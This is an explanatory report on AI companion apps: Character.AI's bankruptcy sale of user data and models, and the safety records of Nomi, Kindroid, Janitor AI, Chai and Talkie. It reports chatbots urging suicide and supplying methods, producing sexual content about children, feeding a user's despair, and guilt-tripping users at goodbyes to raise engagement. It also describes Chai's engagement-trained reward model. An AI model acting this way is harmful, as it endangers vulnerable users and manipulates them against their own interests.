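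The attorneys general also said that the company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell users' personal information. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the states had set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November added assurances from Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that these assurances would expire when the sale closed, and that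 the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after that. The contract also required a court order that let the data move without users' further consent and protected the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. A family with such a claim would have to pursue the bankrupt company or another defendant, such as Google.

Character.AI replied to its critics on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It denied that it was selling information to a data buyer and said chat histories would move with the platform so that existing users could keep them. It said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, and that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would transfer.

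That last promise meets the most urgent objection, but it doesn't protect children whom the company has wrongly recorded as adults.

The promise also does not settle what happens to models already trained on children's conversations. Character.AI has said that it trains its models on users' interactions, and those models are part of the sale. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them, and wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. In a 20 November filing, the states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. One was a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its Kurbo programme, which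 had collected information from children under 13.

Judge Shannon has not yet approved either sale. The hearing has moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs does not complete its purchase, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

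## What do the leaders of Nomi, Kindroid, Janitor AI, Chai and Talkie allow?

When Character.AI was closing its chats to teenagers, several smaller competitors had already attracted users by allowing conversations with fewer limits. Nomi, Chai and Janitor AI set a minimum age of 18, and Apple's App Store rates Kindroid 18+. Their leaders can therefore argue that sexual and violent conversations are a matter for consenting adults, but that argument depends on keeping children out. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 2% had used a companion app meant for adults, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

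### Nomi and the argument against censorship

Hard Fork's *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends* (2024) introduces Alex Cardinell as Nomi's founder and chief executive. He runs it through Glimpse AI, a small self-funded company. According to *Nomi.AI*, a guide to the app by the regulator eSafety, Nomi allows all types of conversations, including sexual and violent ones.

In January 2025, Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who pushes chatbots into strange situations to see what they will do, tested a Nomi companion he had been talking to for five months. Nowatzki, who was never at risk, invented a story in which the companion had died and was speaking to him from the afterlife. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) reported that when Nowatzki said he wanted to join the companion, it encouraged him to kill himself and gave him instructions.

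His made-up story might have explained that result, so in February he tried again with a new companion on its default settings. He told it he was in despair, and within six prompts it recommended suicide methods. He had also turned on a feature that lets a companion write first, and the next day he found two messages urging him to go ahead. Since at least 2023, other users had reported in Nomi's Discord community that their chatbots brought up suicide.

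Nowatzki asked the company to stop its chatbots whenever suicide came up, or at least to show the US crisis line's number. A support worker replied that "we don’t want to put any censorship on our AI’s language and thoughts", and added that the company cared about suicide awareness. Cardinell did not answer Guo's detailed questions. An unnamed representative wrote that blocking words and refusing sensitive topics had "severe consequences of their own", and that Nomi preferred to teach its AI to listen and care. The representative also suggested that malicious users might get around the chatbot's "prosocial instincts".

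The first half of that reply has some merit, since a person who confides in a companion and meets a flat refusal may feel rejected and stop talking. But that risk doesn't justify withholding a crisis number or explain why a model taught to care supplied instructions. The reply's point about malicious users also doesn't fit the February test, in which Nowatzki simply said that he felt suicidal.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Megan Garcia in the Character.AI case, told Guo that what Nomi called censorship was just guardrails. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, said it was irresponsible to attribute a "self" to a model. Nomi's website advertised a companion "with memory and a soul". Describing a filter as an intrusion on someone's thoughts makes an ordinary safety measure seem cruel.

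Raffaele Ciriello, who researches AI companions, also tested Nomi after an anonymous tip. He reports in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* that Nomi gave him detailed instructions for all three within its limit of 50 free messages a day. Because he and Nowatzki were both looking for failures, their tests can't show how often ordinary users encounter them, only that they weren't hard to find.

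Nomi told eSafety that, some time after September 2025, it had added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject encouragement of self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. The model receives this instruction along with the user's messages, and it influences the replies. Unlike a content filter, it does not check the replies, so a model that fails to follow it can still send something dangerous. The change fits the company's stated preference for teaching over blocking. Nomi also said that it held back new models that failed its own tests on self-harm.

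### Kindroid and Janitor AI: fiction for adults

Jerry Meng created Kindroid. Its App Store listing names Beautifully Incorporated as the seller and advertises a companion that "can make the first move" by messaging or calling, as often as the user chooses. One reviewer there reported that conversations had no boundaries, but the pictures contained no nudity.

In *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (January 2024) described screenshots in which a Kindroid chatbot fantasised about having abused a 10-year-old girl. They also saw a Nomi chatbot joking about genocide, and found that Janitor AI made sexual roleplay involving children easy. The founders of all three apps told them guardrails were in place or on the way.

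Jan Zoltkowski, Janitor AI's founder and chief executive, has defended erotic chat more openly than the others. He launched the site in June 2023, and it reached a million users in 17 days, he told Semafor (*The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*, 2023). Users wrote the characters, and OpenAI's models generated most of the replies. OpenAI forbade erotic chat and sent Zoltkowski a cease-and-desist letter that July. He responded by adapting an open model so that the site could operate free of OpenAI's rules. He trained it on users' intimate chats, which he picked by hand from the millions of conversations on the site.

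Zoltkowski returned to the dispute in an opinion piece for The Information in late 2025. By then xAI, Meta and OpenAI had all moved to allow erotica, and he recalled that OpenAI's ban on his site had quietly disappeared within months. He wrote that he chats with the bots himself and that his favourite is a mafiosa. He is right that the larger companies moved towards his position on sex between adults, but that has no bearing on whether his site can keep children out.

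Janitor AI mainly restricts what kind of character is allowed. Its *Minor Related Content* policy, last edited in June 2026, bans all characters under 18, even in wholesome stories, apart from brief background mentions such as a character's daughter. Users may not play a minor either. Creators must state a character's adult age in the personality or scenario field, because the system does not reliably retain what is written elsewhere. Moderators must still disregard the stated age and judge whether the rest of the description gives the impression of a child. The June edit clarified that nobody may present a real minor as an adult.

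JanitorAI's content guidelines allow other dark material. Stories may include sexual assault or torture if the creator tags them and adds specific warnings. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* allows suicidal characters in serious fiction but bans methods and anything that makes suicide seem glamorous or inevitable. These rules for authors suit a published character, which moderators can read in advance, much better than a private chat, where the model generates each reply and the user may not be pretending.

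JanitorAI has relied partly on volunteers to enforce its rules. Semafor spoke to a student who had become a moderator at the company's request. More recently the site has used automated moderation for images, and it asks users to report mistakes. Its policy is to permanently ban anyone "reasonably suspected" of being under 18, which doesn't affect children who give no cause for suspicion. In 2023, users told Semafor that content involving minors was already banned. Only months later, Weiss and Sternlicht found such content easy to produce. The 2026 rules are far more detailed, but there is little public evidence of how well they work.

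### Chai: a death and a measure of success

William Beauchamp, Chai's chief executive, founded the company with Thomas Rialan. eSafety's *Chai AI* describes Chai as an uncensored app for adults where sexual or violent content may appear unprompted.

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai chatbot called Eliza. He had become intensely anxious about climate change. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot, and messages the newspaper saw suggest it fed his despair and did not try to dissuade him. Her account and the messages are evidence that the conversation was dangerous, but they can't establish that it caused his death, and no court appears to have examined the question.

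Beauchamp told the news site Vice that Chai had worked around the clock to add a notice offering help when a user raised an unsafe subject. Vice then tried the app and still got harmful replies about suicide. Rialan said it would be wrong to blame the outside group that built the underlying model, because Chai itself had made the model more emotional, fun and engaging.

Chai had just published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), co-written by both founders, which explains how the company tried to make people talk for longer and come back more often. Chai began with GPT-J, an open language model, in a version trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. It then trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to score the first model's replies.

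A reward model needs examples marked good or bad. Paying people to mark them is slow, so the researchers used users' behaviour instead. In one version, they assumed that the last few replies before a user left were dull and the earlier ones engaging. If they counted the last two as dull, a conversation of 20 replies gave 18 good examples and two bad ones. In another version, they counted a reply as bad if the user had pressed the button for a new one. The reward model learned from millions of such examples to estimate the probability that a reply would be engaging, given the conversation before it. GPT-J then generated four possible replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

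The researchers tested this by randomly giving some users the scored replies and others the ordinary ones (an A/B test). One test followed separate groups of new users for 30 days. The gains below are relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
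| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users disliked did more to bring them back than choosing the replies that kept conversations going longest, which suggests that some of the extra length came from something other than satisfaction. The paper's abstract gives the largest gain in conversation length as 70%, but the highest figure in the detailed results is about 54%, for a different version of GPT-J.

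Irvine and colleagues reasoned that people who enjoy a chat will stay, which is probably true of most users. But their method counts a reply as a success if it draws another message, so a reply that keeps a suicidal user talking by joining in their despair succeeds, while one that persuades them to put the phone down and call a friend fails. This could happen without anyone at Chai intending it. None of the paper's measures, which also included star ratings, recorded how users were doing afterwards, so the tests could not have detected such harm. It is not publicly known whether this reward model was choosing replies for the man in Belgium.

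A reward model can learn to score safety as well as engagement. Chai told eSafety that by 2025 it was using one to prevent harmful replies on the models it hosted, and that it penalised toxic replies in training with a "Family Friendly Score". Chai's later methods therefore balance engagement against other aims, though the company hasn't published comparable test results for them.

### Talkie and the pull of a goodbye

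Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Shanghai company. Yan Junjie, a former executive at the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, founded MiniMax in 2021 and still leads it. The company also runs a sister app, Xingye, for users in China. Talkie disappeared from Apple's US App Store in December 2024, and MiniMax cited unspecified technical reasons, so the removal is poor evidence of a safety failure. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its listing documents, Talkie and Xingye together supplied about a third of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

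Better evidence about Talkie's design comes from Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher who studied Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. He analysed 1,200 goodbyes across the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Talkie, Chai and Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that in 37.4% of cases the chatbot responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. A follow-up study found that these tactics could raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The percentage covers all six apps together, so it doesn't show how often Talkie or Chai used these tactics.

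### What Australia made the companies disclose

In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Nomi, Chai, Character.AI and Chub AI, a site that offers uncensored characters, requiring them to explain how they protected children. It published their answers in March 2026. eSafety did not test the answers, but the companies had to respond by law and disclosed much that their leaders had not volunteered.

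| July to September 2025 | Nomi | Chai | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | 6.5, including engineers working on it part-time | 37, including 11 contracted moderators |
| On finding an underage user | Permanent ban or suspension | No action | Permanent ban or suspension |
| On detecting self-harm in a user's message | No referral to help | No referral to help | Referral to help |
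| Later changes | Hidden safety instruction; promise of more age assurance | Chat for paying users only in Australia | Age assurance; end of chat for under-18s |

None of them had robust age assurance. Nomi did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, including its own main one. It told eSafety that a well-trained language model would detect distress and respond with empathy by itself. Nomi had taken the same position with Nowatzki, whose tests are evidence against it.

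Chai's entry on self-harm is surprising, given what Beauchamp had promised in 2023. Chai told the regulator that it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model that offered "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety found that it had not directed users to help. The difference may be because Chai was still introducing a system to redirect these messages. If so, the safeguard was incomplete more than two years after the Belgian man's death.

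Nomi and Chai also did not say they reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Nomi's penalty for users who repeatedly tried to generate it was a seven-day suspension, which eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material.

eSafety welcomed the later changes. Chub AI left the country instead. A subscription may deter some children, though paying is not proof of age. Since 9 March 2026 Australian codes have required companion chatbots either to prevent sexually explicit content or to use suitable age assurance, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for defying a direction to comply.

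Kindroid, Janitor AI and Talkie received no notices, so much less is known about their staffing and checks. Cardinell, Meng, Zoltkowski, Beauchamp and Yan do not appear to have commented publicly on the companion laws in California and New York or on eSafety's findings. Yan also does not seem to have addressed the Chinese rules on emotional dependence, which are directly relevant to an app like Xingye.

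### Where restricted users go

Strict rules at one company can send users to another. Chub AI's founder, who goes by Lore, told Weiss and Sternlicht that he created the site because Character.AI would not allow certain things. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found developers ready to offer them.

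Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau that people were leaving Character.AI and said of profiting from this, "You’d be stupid not to." He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong said that users from Character.AI's communities came to his platform, OpenCharacter, almost immediately. OpenCharacter let users connect models with the safety training removed, and had about 100,000 users by June 2026. Luong had read many of the chats. Most were romantic or sexual, and he thought the users were fairly young, but he didn't collect their ages. He has since sold the platform.

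Many such sites only require users to tick a box as proof of age. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI alone in three weeks, could read every conversation on it, even though the site promised users encryption and privacy. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run a roleplay app from Romania and review flagged messages themselves. Fancsiki raised the minimum age from 13 to 16 but said stronger checks would drive users away.

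This evidence consists mostly of developers' own accounts and Reddit posts. It shows that some users, including teenagers, moved to other apps, but not what share of those who lost access did so, how many stopped altogether, or how many went to Nomi, Chai or Janitor AI. A ban could still reduce total harm if most teenagers gave up, even if those who kept looking ended up on worse apps.

National rules have the same problem. Before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, it told users there that the law restricted some characters and asked them to use a VPN, which can disguise a user's location.
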